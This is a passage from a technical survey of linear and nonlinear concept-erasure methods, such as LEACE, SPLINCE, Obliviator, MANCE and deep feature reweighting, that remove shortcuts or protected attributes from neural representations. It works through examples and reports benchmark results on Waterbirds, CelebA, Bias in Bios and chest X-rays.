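Erasing the background with LEACE moves the two most common groups, waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, closer together. Suppose a classifier scores waterbirds higher than landbirds by an average of d on either background. Waterbirds make up a larger share of the images with water (π₊) than of those with land (π₋), so the average score would normally be higher over water. Linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal, so LEACE has to lower every score over water by (π₊ − π₋)d relative to scores over land. For example, suppose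 the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, π₊ − π₋ = 0.5, and the classifier ranks a waterbird above a landbird 90% of the time when they share a background. It will then rank a waterbird over water above a landbird over land only 74% of the time, and a waterbird over land above a landbird over water 97% of the time.

Holstege and colleagues had seen this pattern on Waterbirds. After INLP, R-LACE or LEACE, classifiers did much worse on the common combinations of bird and background than on the rare ones. After INLP, one classifier used a water background as evidence for a landbird.

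### Erasing within each label

He and colleagues propose TC-LEACE, a version of LEACE that aims for task-conditional guardedness instead. Let c₁ and c₀ be the covariances of z with the shortcut among examples with each label. TC-LEACE whitens and unwhitens z as LEACE does, but in between it projects out both R⁻¹c₁ and R⁻¹c₀, so it removes at most two directions. Fitting it requires labels for both the task and the shortcut, but applying it requires neither. It turns (y, s) into (y, 0.8y), which keeps the label and contains no information about the shortcut beyond what the label provides.

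They tested it on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They wanted to know whether hospitals can share representations for diagnosing a collapsed lung without revealing which patients had a chest drain. The lung had collapsed in 88% of the images with a drain and 11% of those without, so π₊ − π₋ was 0.77. The table shows the AUC of linear classifiers on representations from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. The treated column compares collapsed lungs with a drain against images with no collapse and no drain, and the untreated column compares collapsed lungs without a drain against those same images.

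| Edit | Collapsed lung, all | Treated | Untreated | Drain, within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.907 | 0.949 | 0.886 | 0.822 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.614 | 0.808 | 0.606 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.865 | 0.887 | 0.854 | 0.624 |

LEACE did the most damage to detection of the treated cases, as the theory predicts. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the overall loss while leaving about as much information about drains within each diagnosis as LEACE did. But neither edit improved detection of untreated cases, which doctors most need to find. No image in that comparison has a drain, so the drop from 0.886 mostly reflects lost core information.

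TC-LEACE doesn't reach 0.5 in the last column because only 170 images in the dataset show a drain without a collapsed lung. Each fitting set contained about 100 of them, which is very few for estimating a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted and tested the erasers on the same images, TC-LEACE brought the AUC to 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 for LEACE. Small samples therefore don't fully explain the leak that remains after LEACE.

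The problem is smaller when the correlation is weak. He and colleagues also used 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, with |π₊ − π₋| between 0 and 0.68. LEACE's average loss in AUC from comparisons between different shortcut groups was only 0.011 to 0.014, depending on the encoder. The loss was 0.031 to 0.039 in the most strongly associated third of the pairs, where TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of it. In the most weakly associated third, TC-LEACE did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. TC-LEACE's average advantage over all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Their formula predicted LEACE's loss well from measurements made before the erasure, with an R² of 0.92 to 0.96 across pairs, so it could help in choosing an eraser.

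### Would balancing the groups first help?

If all four groups are the same size, π₊ − π₋ = 0 and the conflict disappears. In the (y, s) example, LEACE fitted on balanced data removes exactly the second entry, leaving (y, 0) on both the balanced data and the original, correlated data. On the correlated data, s isn't linearly guarded because y still predicts it, but this is the better outcome when removing a shortcut because the edit keeps y.

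Balancing doesn't guarantee task-conditional guardedness, though. Let z = ys, with y and s independent. The average of z is zero for both values of s, so LEACE erases nothing. But z equals s among waterbirds and −s among landbirds, so a linear probe can predict s perfectly from z within either label. He et al. give an equivalent example.

Balancing the data does not make INLP safe either. On Synthetic-Text, Kumar and colleagues' classifiers collapsed even when label and shortcut were uncorrelated. In a high-dimensional representation, core features may separate a probe's few margin points by chance.

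Balancing the data can also leave few images to work with. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set has 56 images, so a balanced subset would have 224, far fewer than the 2,048 entries of a ResNet-50 representation. Weighting the rare images more heavily keeps all the data, but the estimates for the smallest group still depend on 56 images. Anyone who has balanced data can also retrain the last layer on it, as Kirichenko and colleagues do, without erasing anything. Erasure makes more sense when other people will build their own classifiers on the representation or when retraining is impractical.

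### Estimating both subspaces together

Joint subspace estimation (JSE), from Holstege and colleagues, is meant to keep the shortcut's probe from using core features by fitting a probe for the label at the same time. It assumes that the shortcut and label subspaces are orthogonal, so it constrains the weight vectors of the two logistic regressions to be perpendicular. In the example with the four birds, max-margin probes fitted separately have weight vectors along (1, 0) for the bird and (1, 2) for the background. The angle between these is 63°, so the constraint rules out that pair.

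One pair of directions may still contain a mixture, so JSE repeats the fit in two nested loops:

1. The inner loop fits both probes, projects out the label's direction, and repeats until no proper label direction is left. The shortcut's direction from the last fit should then be free of core features.
2. The outer loop stores that shortcut direction, projects it out of the original representation, and runs the inner loop again to look for another one.
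3. A direction counts as belonging to the shortcut only if it predicts the shortcut better than guessing the majority value and predicts the shortcut better than it predicts the label. Statistical tests decide both questions, and the outer loop stops when a direction fails.

The second test in step 3 is the main difference from INLP, which keeps removing directions as long as any direction predicts the shortcut. On artificial data with 20 dimensions and a correlation of 0.8 between the core feature and the shortcut, JSE removed one direction and left the core feature in place. INLP removed directions that mixed the core feature with the shortcut until the core feature was gone.

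Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers on correlated data and tested them on uncorrelated data. JSE did better than INLP, R-LACE, LEACE and adversarial removal on the artificial data, Waterbirds and CelebA, especially when the correlation was strong. Its accuracy still fell as the correlation grew. On MultiNLI, with "!!" at the end of the second sentence as the shortcut, JSE only matched LEACE and R-LACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made the two features overlap in BERT's representation, which would violate the assumption that they lie in separate subspaces.

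They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' test with a BERT classifier trained on text without "!!". JSE was the only eraser that didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. LEACE and R-LACE reduced it more as the correlation grew, so the problem isn't limited to INLP.

JSE doesn't provide linear guardedness, because the core features it keeps still predict the shortcut. He and colleagues proved that no method can provide linear guardedness while keeping the label information and hiding the shortcut among examples with the same label.

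### Preserving the covariance with the label

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, keep linear guardedness and add a second requirement. Let c be the covariance of z with the shortcut, as before, and d its covariance with the label. Their method, SPLINCE, finds the matrix P that changes the representation least while satisfying

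Pc = 0 and Pd = d.

LEACE requires only Pc = 0. For a binary label and shortcut, SPLINCE subtracts along c as LEACE does, but instead of measuring the shortcut with Σ⁻¹c, it uses

h = Σ⁻¹c − kΣ⁻¹d,

where k is chosen so that h · d = 0. The edit is then

r(z) = z − c × [h · (z − μ)] / (h · c).

Substituting c for z − μ gives zero, and substituting d gives d, so the edit meets both requirements. It exists unless c and d are parallel. In whitened coordinates, h is the part of c perpendicular to d, and any other direction would add unnecessary change, so this edit is the smallest possible.

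In the (y, s) example with correlation 0.8, c = (0.8, 1) and d = (1, 0.8), so h is proportional to (−0.8, 1). The result is

r(z) = (y − 0.8s)/0.36 × (1, 0.8).

Both entries are multiples of LEACE's y − 0.8s, by about 2.8 in the first and 2.2 in the second. SPLINCE restores the covariance with the label by magnifying what LEACE leaves. This raises the average squared change from 1.64 with LEACE to 4.56 with SPLINCE. The magnification in the first entry is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the shortcut and the label, so it exceeds 10 at ρ = 0.95.

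Someone who then trains a new linear classifier without a penalty on its weights will get the same predictions with either projection. An invertible linear map always connects the two sets of edited vectors, so the classifier can rescale its weights to compensate. Holstege and colleagues proved this for any two projections that remove the same directions, provided the loss has a unique minimum. On the chest X-rays, He and colleagues confirmed it by finding that SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 in AUC after retraining.

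SPLINCE can change the predictions in two situations. The first is when training penalises large weights, because a weaker label signal needs a larger weight. The second is when the last layer stays fixed, because its existing weights then act on different vectors.

The first situation arose in a version of *Bias in Bios* with professors and non-professors, where Holstege and colleagues varied the correlation between profession and gender. At the strongest correlation, LEACE preserved only 7% of the squared length of the label's covariance, while SPLINCE preserved all of it. With a weight penalty, SPLINCE gave higher average and worst-group accuracy when the correlation was strong. The difference vanished as they weakened the penalty, which suggests that the advantage came from the size of the signal, not from additional information. On the full dataset of 28 occupations, where the correlation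 with gender is weaker, accuracy after retraining was 81.6% with either method.

The second situation is common with language models, whose last layer takes a lot of compute to retrain. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models sentence openings such as "The plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They wanted to remove the effect of stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, but keep the effect of factual gender, such as a waiter being a man and a waitress a woman. Each cell shows the factor by which the odds of "he" change when the stereotype score and the factual score rise by one unit. A factor of 1 means no effect.

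| Model | No edit | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 / 15.71 | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.79 / 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 / 20.2 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.81 / 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 / 19.02 | 0.88 / 7.68 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

Both edits remove most of the stereotype effect, and SPLINCE keeps more of the factual effect. In the two Llama 2 models, SPLINCE makes the factual effect much stronger than it was before the edit, so preserving the covariance doesn't necessarily preserve the model's behaviour. The magnification in the (y, s) example may partly explain this.

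Holstege and colleagues tested three Llama models on identifying which profession a pronoun refers to. SPLINCE raised accuracy more than the other erasers did in two of the three models. Accuracy fell as they applied SPLINCE to more layers. They also lack a theory of when preserving the covariance with the label should help.

The incompatibility theorem still applies to SPLINCE, because SPLINCE keeps both linear guardedness and the label signal. In the example, the first entry is 0.56 for waterbirds over water and 5 for waterbirds over land, so a linear probe trained only on waterbirds can still predict the background.

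### When removing a shortcut raises the error

So far, the damage has come from erasers that change core features. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a shortcut can raise the error even when the core features stay exactly as they were. In their simplest example, the core features z₁ and z₂ determine both the target and the shortcut:

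y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂.

The training set has one example, with z = (1, 0), s = 1 and y = 2. Many linear models fit it perfectly, and Khani and Liang choose the one with the smallest squared weights, which is what gradient descent tends to find.

- Without the shortcut, the model is 2z₁, with a squared length of 4. It gives z₂ no weight because z₂ was zero in training.
- With the shortcut, the model is z₁ + s, with a squared length of only 2. Since s = z₁ + αz₂, it predicts 2z₁ + αz₂.

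The correct weight on z₂ is 2. Removing the shortcut therefore raises the error for any α between 0 and 4, because α is then closer to 2 than 0 is. The shortcut adds no information to z₁ and z₂, but for these values of α it leads the model to a better guess about a direction in which the training data never varied. For α outside this range, the guess is worse. In a larger example, the same shortcut helps on inputs that vary in one unseen direction and hurts on inputs that vary in another.

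Khani and Liang proved that removing a shortcut can raise the error even in balanced data, where the shortcut is independent of the target in both the training and test sets. Whether the error rises depends on how the core features are distributed, which nobody can tell from the target and the shortcut alone.

They tested this by training small neural networks on 1,000 labelled examples, with and without the shortcut's value as an extra input. In Double-MNIST, each image shows two digits. The left digit is the label, and the right digit is the shortcut, which matches the label 90% of the time. In CelebA, the label was lipstick and the shortcut was earrings. The table gives accuracy in percent.

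| Dataset and group | With the shortcut | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST, all | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| Digits match | 96.6 | 94.8 |
| Digits differ | 53.4 | 64.1 |
| CelebA, all | 83.5 | 82.5 |
| Lipstick and earrings | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| Earrings only | 33.3 | 59.1 |

Average accuracy fell slightly, but accuracy rose by 11 points when the digits differed and by 26 points for people who wore only earrings. This trade is worthwhile if shortcuts are a concern. On Double-MNIST, the gap between the two models shrank with more training data, as the theory predicts, because more data leaves fewer directions unseen.

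Removing one shortcut can also make a model rely more on another. In a linear example with two shortcuts, removing one raises the other's weight from 2/3 to 1. Khani and Liang found a small effect of this kind on CelebA, where the network became more sensitive to earrings when they withheld hair colour.

Unlabelled data can recover most of the lost accuracy. Khani and Liang used the original network, which relied on the shortcut, to label 50,000 more images, and then trained a network without the shortcut on those labels. On CelebA, the new network's average accuracy was 83.2%, almost as high as the original network's, and its accuracy on people with only earrings was still 58.7%. Their linear theory doesn't explain the accuracy on people with only earrings, because it implies that the new network should make exactly the same predictions as the one that labelled the data.

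## What nonlinear classifiers recover after linear erasure

A linear eraser can leave nearly all the information about a shortcut in a form that a nonlinear classifier can use. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) used LEACE, a linear eraser, to remove the background from a ResNet-50's representations of Waterbirds images. They trained small neural networks to predict the background from the representations before and after erasure. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the networks scored 79.8 before erasure and 74.6 after. For gender in biographies of surgeons and nurses, the scores were 98.9 and 98.1.

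Whether this matters depends on what people will do with the edited vectors. The definition of linear guardedness by Belrose and colleagues extends to other families of predictors, and erasure methods aim at one of three strengths:

- Linear guardedness covers weighted sums of the entries of z.
- Guardedness in a kernel space covers weighted sums of a fixed list of nonlinear features of z, such as all products of two entries.
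- Statistical independence covers every predictor, because the edited vectors have the same distribution for each value of s.

### What a linear classifier's answers reveal

People often see only the class that a linear last layer predicts from the edited vectors, not the vectors themselves. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* examines whether those classes can reveal an attribute that a linear probe can't predict from the vectors.

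A two-class linear classifier's answer can't help predict s if no threshold on a weighted sum of the representation's entries predicts s better than a constant guess. The answer depends only on whether one such sum exceeds a threshold. Someone who predicts s from the answer can repeat it, reverse it or ignore it. Repeating or reversing it is again a threshold on a weighted sum, and ignoring it is a constant guess, so none of the three does better than a constant guess.

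The condition concerns thresholds, and linear guardedness doesn't ensure it. In the earlier LEACE example, a threshold at zero still predicts s correctly 90% of the time. The paper therefore states its theorem for classifiers that output only two possible probabilities, so that their loss depends only on how often they are right. When both values of s are equally common, the condition is very demanding. If it holds exactly, every weighted sum of the entries has the same distribution for both values of s, so the whole vector is independent of s by the Cramér-Wold theorem. In practice the condition holds approximately. If no threshold beats chance by more than ε, how often a two-class classifier gives a particular answer differs between the two values of s by at most 2ε.

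With more classes, the answers can reveal s completely, even in the earlier linearly guarded example where z = (a, b) and s = ab. Suppose a classifier has four classes with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). The class with the highest score is the quadrant that contains the point, and the quadrant determines s. Each score is linear in z and uncorrelated with s, so a linear probe fitted to any one of them has no lower loss than a constant guess. The classifier's answer can still reveal s because choosing the highest of the four scores is a nonlinear operation.

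The general construction works whenever flat boundaries cut the space into regions that each contain only one value of s. Each boundary is the set of points where some weighted sum is zero. Each region gets its own class, whose score adds up all these weighted sums, each with the sign that makes it positive inside that region. For a point in the region, every term of its own class's score is positive, while any other class's score has the same terms with at least one sign flipped. The point's own class therefore has the highest score, so the predicted class reveals s.

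*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* tests this on *Bias in Bios*, after R-LACE had erased gender from BERT's representations. The experiment trained two linear classifiers together, one that assigned each biography to an arbitrary class unrelated to occupation and another that predicted gender from that class. Such a pair is a small neural network whose hidden neurons are the classes. With four to eight classes, it recovered gender almost perfectly. Classifiers trained for ordinary tasks may leak much less. In a separate test on 15 pairs of occupations, two-class occupation classifiers revealed far less about gender than classifiers trained to reveal it.

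### What projection leaves in a dataset

Projection can also leave the erased labels recoverable from the arrangement of a dataset's vectors, even when they can't be recovered from any single vector. In *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, Johansson (2024) studied the effects of fitting a projection on a whole dataset and then releasing the projected vectors.

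After mean projection, the two groups have the same mean, m. Set aside one example x from a group of n. The mean of the other n − 1 is

m − (x − m)/(n − 1),

which lies on the far side of m from x. Suppose a group has three examples, at 1, 2 and 6, so that its mean is 3, like that of the other group. Without the example at 6, the group's mean is 1.5, and 6 is now closer to the other group's mean. A classifier that assigns x to the group with the nearer mean, after training on all the other examples, therefore gets x wrong. This happens for every example except one that lies exactly at m, so the accuracy of this leave-one-out test is zero. If the vectors were really independent of the attribute, the accuracy would be near chance.

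Johansson found the same pattern after using INLP to erase positive or negative sentiment from vectors for product reviews. Cross-validated accuracy fell far below chance within a few rounds, and almost to zero when the vectors were based on word counts. An example's nearest neighbour tended to have the opposite label, especially when the vectors had many more entries than there were examples.

This makes it possible to recover the labels without knowing any of them. Anti-clustering sorts examples into groups whose members are as unlike each other as possible, and on the projected data it often reproduced the original labels perfectly. It could do this even when Johansson started from random vectors with random labels, so the projection itself had added the label information to the data.

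Fitting the projection on separate examples removes the effect. The effect probably matters little if the projected vectors are used only to train a model for new inputs, but it makes cross-validation within the projected dataset a bad check on erasure. An accuracy of 10% for a two-valued attribute looks like successful erasure, although reversing every prediction would give 90%.

### Linear erasure in a kernel space

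An obvious way to handle nonlinear classifiers is to compute nonlinear features first and apply a linear eraser to those. A kernel function k(z, z′) makes this practical because it gives the dot product of two vectors' features without computing the features themselves, which may be infinite in number. KCE is a kernel version of R-LACE, and kSAL is a kernel version of the orthogonal eraser SAL.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this is not enough because the guarantee covers only linear predictors on the edited features, and a classifier can apply a further nonlinear function to them. For example, when s = ab and the features are (a, b, ab), the three features are uncorrelated with each other and only ab is correlated with s. A linear eraser therefore deletes ab and leaves (a, b). These two features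 are linearly guarded, but multiplying them recovers s. Richer features don't solve the problem, because the remaining features may still determine the deleted one.

FaRM and its kernel version KRaM, both by Chowdhury and colleagues, instead use the coding rate, which is roughly the number of bits needed to describe a set of vectors to a given precision. It is larger for vectors that are more spread out. KRaM trains a network to spread out the vectors of examples with the same attribute value, while keeping the coding rate of the whole dataset close to its original value. Each group then has to fill much of the space that the whole dataset fills, so the groups overlap. For a yes-or-no attribute, however, the coding rate depends only on the average products of pairs of vector entries within each group, so two groups can have the same averages and still have different distributions.

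### A measure of dependence

Akbari and colleagues aim for full independence, so they need to measure how far z is from being independent of s. A linear measure is the sum of the squared covariances between s and each entry of z. For a binary s, this sum is zero exactly when z linearly guards s. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, computes the same kind of sum using kernel features of z and s instead of their raw values. With suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel, it is zero only when z and s are independent.

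For n examples, an estimate is

HSIC = trace(KHLH)/n².

The matrix K holds the kernel value for every pair of representations, and L holds it for every pair of attribute values. Multiplying by H = I − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is a column of ones, subtracts averages. The estimate is large when pairs with similar representations also tend to have similar attribute values.

In the s = ab example, the four points are the corners of a square, and opposite corners have the same value of s. Let L be 1 for pairs with equal s and 0 otherwise. Subtracting averages turns these values into +½ and −½. Under the Gaussian kernel, a corner has similarity 1 with itself, some value p < 1 with each neighbouring corner, and p² with the opposite one. In each row, the products of matching entries in K and the centred L sum to ½(1 + p²) − ½(2p) = ½(1 − p)², so HSIC is (1 − p)²/8, which is positive. With ordinary dot products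 in K, the similarities are 2, 0, 0 and −2 and HSIC is zero, so the Gaussian kernel detects a dependence that covariance misses.

### Obliviator

Obliviator (Akbari et al.) alternates between two steps. Let z be the original representation and zᵢ the version at the start of round i.

1. Train a small network that turns zᵢ into a new vector t, minimising HSIC(t, s) − τ₁HSIC(t, z) − τ₂HSIC(t, zᵢ) − τ₃HSIC(t, y). The first term removes the attribute. The others, whose weights τ someone has to choose, preserve information about the original vector, the current vector and the task label y. Without task labels, the last term drops out.
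2. Compute kernel features of t and find the combinations of them that have zero covariance with the features of s. Among these, keep the ones that covary most with z, zᵢ and y. They become the input to the next round.

The terms for z and zᵢ help even when task labels are available. HSIC adds many dependencies into one number, so training may lose a weak one. Useful information that is only weakly linked to y may still stand out in z. The second step imposes only the same kind of linear condition as kSAL, so it can't make t independent of s by itself, but it makes the useful information easier for the next round's network to find.

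Obliviator was tested on *Bias in Bios* and on two tasks with tweets, predicting sentiment and predicting whether the tweet mentioned another user. In the tweet tasks, the attribute to be erased was the author's race, inferred from dialect. The measure after each round was the highest accuracy among several nonlinear probes. Obliviator brought this accuracy close to chance on all three tasks. The table shows how many percentage points above chance it remained with the best earlier method.

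| BERT representations | Mentions | Sentiment | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, erasure with task labels | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Frozen, erasure without task labels | 12 | 9 | 8 |

The earlier methods included INLP, kSAL, FaRM, KRaM and a form of adversarial training.

Reaching independence lowered task accuracy on the tweets only a little when Obliviator could use task labels, and more when it couldn't. The loss also depended on the model that produced the representations. On *Bias in Bios*, GPT-2 gave about the same results as BERT, whereas a one-billion-parameter Llama model lost less accuracy. With a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and task labels, occupation accuracy had fallen only mildly when gender prediction reached chance. The biographies are the same for every model, so Akbari and colleagues conclude that much of the loss reflects how a particular model mixes gender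 with occupation.

The loss of accuracy was larger when they skewed the sample. In one version of the sentiment task, 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English. They attribute the larger loss to a biased estimate of HSIC. A simpler reason also applies. If predictions are independent of dialect, they must be "happy" equally often for both dialects, while the true rates are 80% and 20% (assuming equally many happy and sad tweets). Even the best possible predictor would then be wrong in at least 30% of cases, however well HSIC was estimated.

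### Keeping edits near real representations

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from the assumption that the vectors a network actually produces lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. An edit that moves a vector off this surface may damage other information. MANCE therefore moves vectors only along it:

1. Train a nonlinear probe for the attribute, and compute for each vector the direction in which the probe's output changes fastest.
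2. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the unedited representations, and use the main directions in which they vary as an estimate of the surface nearby.
3. Project the probe's direction onto those directions, giving more weight to the ones in which the neighbours vary more.
4. Subtract part of the vector's component along the result. A cap limits the move to a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.
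5. Repeat, training a new probe every eight rounds.

The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then projects out the two directions in which the groups' covariances differ most.

Avitan and colleagues ran 119 tests. Thirty-nine covered three attributes (gender, sycophancy and safety) in each of 13 language models. The other 80 covered each of the 40 CelebA attributes twice, once with control attributes strongly correlated with the target and once with weakly correlated ones. The edit was supposed to preserve the control attributes. The table gives the language model results. Leakage is how many percentage points more accurate a new nonlinear probe was than the majority guess after an edit that could lower accuracy on the control task by at most one or three points. It is averaged over only the tests that stayed within that limit, and the number in parentheses is how many of the 39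 did.

| Method | Limit of 1 point | Limit of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ without the manifold | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |

MANCE++ had the greatest advantage over Obliviator where the attribute and the control task were closely linked. With a limit of five points, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance in 12 of the 13 language models, while Obliviator did so in none. On CelebA with strongly correlated controls and a limit of three points, MANCE++ stayed within the limit for 34 attributes and Obliviator for 15.

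The version without the manifold also replaced the cap on each vector's movement with a single step size for all vectors, so either change could explain the difference. The paper also gives conflicting figures for Obliviator, which weakens the comparison with it. The table above has Obliviator within the one-point limit in all 39 tests, but another table has it within that limit in only 13, with no leakage in any of them.

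MANCE does not guarantee independence. The final probe was a network tested with only one hidden-layer size, 128 neurons, and a different probe might recover more. The local estimate of the surface is also less accurate where real representations are sparse or the surface bends sharply. The edited vectors do stay in the original space, so people can put them back into the network. This is a practical advantage over Obliviator, which may change the number of entries.

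### Erasure by reconstruction and independence

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a simpler objective than Obliviator and offer a theorem about its ideal solution. An encoder turns z into a code t, and a decoder tries to reconstruct z from t together with the attribute s. Training minimises

average squared reconstruction error + λ HSIC(t, s).

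Because the decoder receives s separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. The method uses no task labels.

The theorem assumes that z is a function of s and some hidden variables u, that different combinations of u and s always give different representations, and that u is independent of s. If reconstruction is perfect and t is independent of s, then t contains as much information about z as any code independent of s can. The proof is short. When t is computed from z and is independent of s, the information it carries about z is

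H(z | s) − H(z | t, s),

where H(z | s) is the uncertainty about z that remains once s is known. Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero, and the first doesn't depend on the code. Under the assumptions, H(z | s) is also the total uncertainty about u, so nothing about u is lost.

The theorem describes the best possible outcome and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. A more basic problem for shortcuts is that the core features predict the shortcut in the training data, so they can't be the independent u. In the LEACE example, the representation is z = (y, s), and label and shortcut are equal 90% of the time. The code t = ys records only whether they are equal. It is independent of s, since the rate is 90% for both values of s, and a decoder given s can compute y = ts and reconstruct z exactly. Both conditions of the theorem therefore hold, with u = ys. But t alone contains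 no information about the label, since y is +1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half, whichever value t takes. Apart from renaming its two values, no other code meets both conditions here.

(As in the earlier example from He and colleagues, anyone who knows the label can still recover the shortcut, since s = ty.)

The loss is much smaller on real representations, which have many more entries. On *Bias in Bios* with BERT, the new method kept occupation accuracy at about 74% when a nonlinear probe's accuracy on gender was about 56%, close to the 53.7% from always guessing the majority. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator's occupation accuracy was about 61% with task labels and 56% without them. The new method also did better than Obliviator on GPT-2, Llama and DeepSeek representations. Simai and colleagues attribute this advantage to the reconstruction term. Multiplying the code by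 a tiny number can bring its HSIC with z close to zero without losing any information, so HSIC is a poor measure of how much information survives. Simai and colleagues did not compare their method with MANCE.

They also simulated what happens when the independence assumption fails. They made a four-valued attribute depend on the first of three hidden variables and varied the strength of that dependence. A nonlinear probe for the attribute stayed at chance throughout, and the two unrelated variables remained almost fully recoverable. But recovery of the first variable, which would be the core feature in a shortcut problem, declined steadily as the dependence grew.

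The codes from real data were not fully independent either. On the mentions task, the main kind of probe, a neural network, predicted dialect with about 53% accuracy, and a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 57.3%, compared with 50.1% for guessing the majority class. An independence test based on HSIC never rejected independence in 20 samples of 1,000 examples, but with 5,000 examples per sample it did so in 13 of 20 for the mentions task and 10 of 20 for sentiment. It rejected independence every time for the original BERT representations. The dependence that remains in the codes is therefore very small, and detecting it takes thousands of examples.

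### Does robustness require independence?

As noted earlier, robustness doesn't require a bird classifier's answers to be independent of the background, because it does no harm if its correct answers correlate with the background. On Waterbirds, independence would also lower accuracy, because 85% of the training images with water show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those with land. A classifier whose answers were independent of the background would have to answer "waterbird" equally often over both. By the same arithmetic as for the tweets, it could classify at most 78.4% of the training images correctly, even with access to the true labels, compared with 76.8% for a classifier that always answers "landbird".

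Pont and Garth's measurements fit this argument, though not on every dataset. They edited representations from frozen encoders, trained a new linear classifier on the correlated training data and measured its worst-group accuracy. Leakage is measured with a nonlinear probe, on the same 0 to 100 scale as at the start of this section.

| Edit | Waterbirds: worst group | Waterbirds: leakage | Surgeons and nurses: worst group | Surgeons and nurses: leakage |
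|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 98.9 |
| INLP | 27.9 | 71.0 | 59.5 | 93.6 |
| LEACE | 13.7 | 74.6 | 59.5 | 98.1 |
| Obliviator | 18.7 | 68.4 | 58.2 | 93.4 |
| KRaM | 9.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 76.6 |
| Rearrangement, then LEACE | 74.5 | 78.6 | 81.6 | 98.6 |

KRaM had the least nonlinear leakage and the lowest worst-group accuracy on both datasets. It also leaked least on two other datasets, but its worst-group accuracy was the highest of the existing erasers on one, the mentions task, and about average on the other, a collection of online comments.

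Pont and Garth chose each method's settings to bring a linear probe's score below 10, not to limit nonlinear leakage. This probably explains why Obliviator leaks so much here even though its leakage was close to chance in its own paper. KRaM's low leakage may also come from a general loss of information. Its average accuracy on the Waterbirds test set was 78.4%, barely above the 77.8% for always answering "landbird", while LEACE's was 85.7%.

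For the last row, Pont and Garth first trained a small network to rearrange the representation so that erasing the background would remove less information about the bird, and then applied LEACE. Worst-group accuracy rose far above that of the unedited representation, although a nonlinear probe could still predict the background almost as well as before. The new classifier was linear, so it couldn't use the background information that remained. A neural network trained on the same vectors could, and doing so would help it fit the training data, where background and bird are correlated. Nonlinear leakage is therefore a problem for robustness mainly when a nonlinear classifier, or more layers of the original network, will process the edited representation.

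## Whether core features can be read linearly

In deep feature reweighting (DFR), Kirichenko and colleagues retrain the last layer on balanced groups and leave the shortcut in the representation. DFR requires the core features to be linearly decodable but, unlike the erasure methods, doesn't require the shortcut to be linearly decodable or to have its own subspace. It assumes that ordinary training produces good core features even when the shortcut also predicts the label, and that the last layer merely gives them too little weight.

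### The procedure and its results

DFR has four steps:

1. Train the whole network on the unbalanced data in the ordinary way, then discard the last layer.
2. Take held-out examples with group labels. Keep all of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of every other group.
3. Compute the representations of these examples, rescale each entry to mean 0 and variance 1, and fit a logistic regression. The fit includes a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to exactly zero.
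4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with new random samples, and average the weights.

The penalty strength is the only setting to tune. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The middle row shows results for the method of Sagawa and colleagues, which needs group labels for the entire training set. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not and grouped by the identities they mention, such as a gender or a religion.

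| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Minimising the worst group's loss | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

DFR lowers average accuracy somewhat, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, because the shortcut helps on the common groups. Retraining more of the network was no better. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the small balanced set, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.6%.

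A network's own worst-group accuracy was a poor measure of what its representation contained. With a stronger penalty on large weights during ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped from 74.9% to 24.1%, but DFR still raised it to 88.0%.

Another experiment removed the rare groups from the training set, so that the background predicted the bird perfectly. The resulting network got 38.4% accuracy on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 94% on the same birds against plain grey, about the same as a network trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the class score for a Waterbirds image is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A subspace split would produce this pattern, but one additive score doesn't prove that the whole representation splits.

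### Why retraining helps

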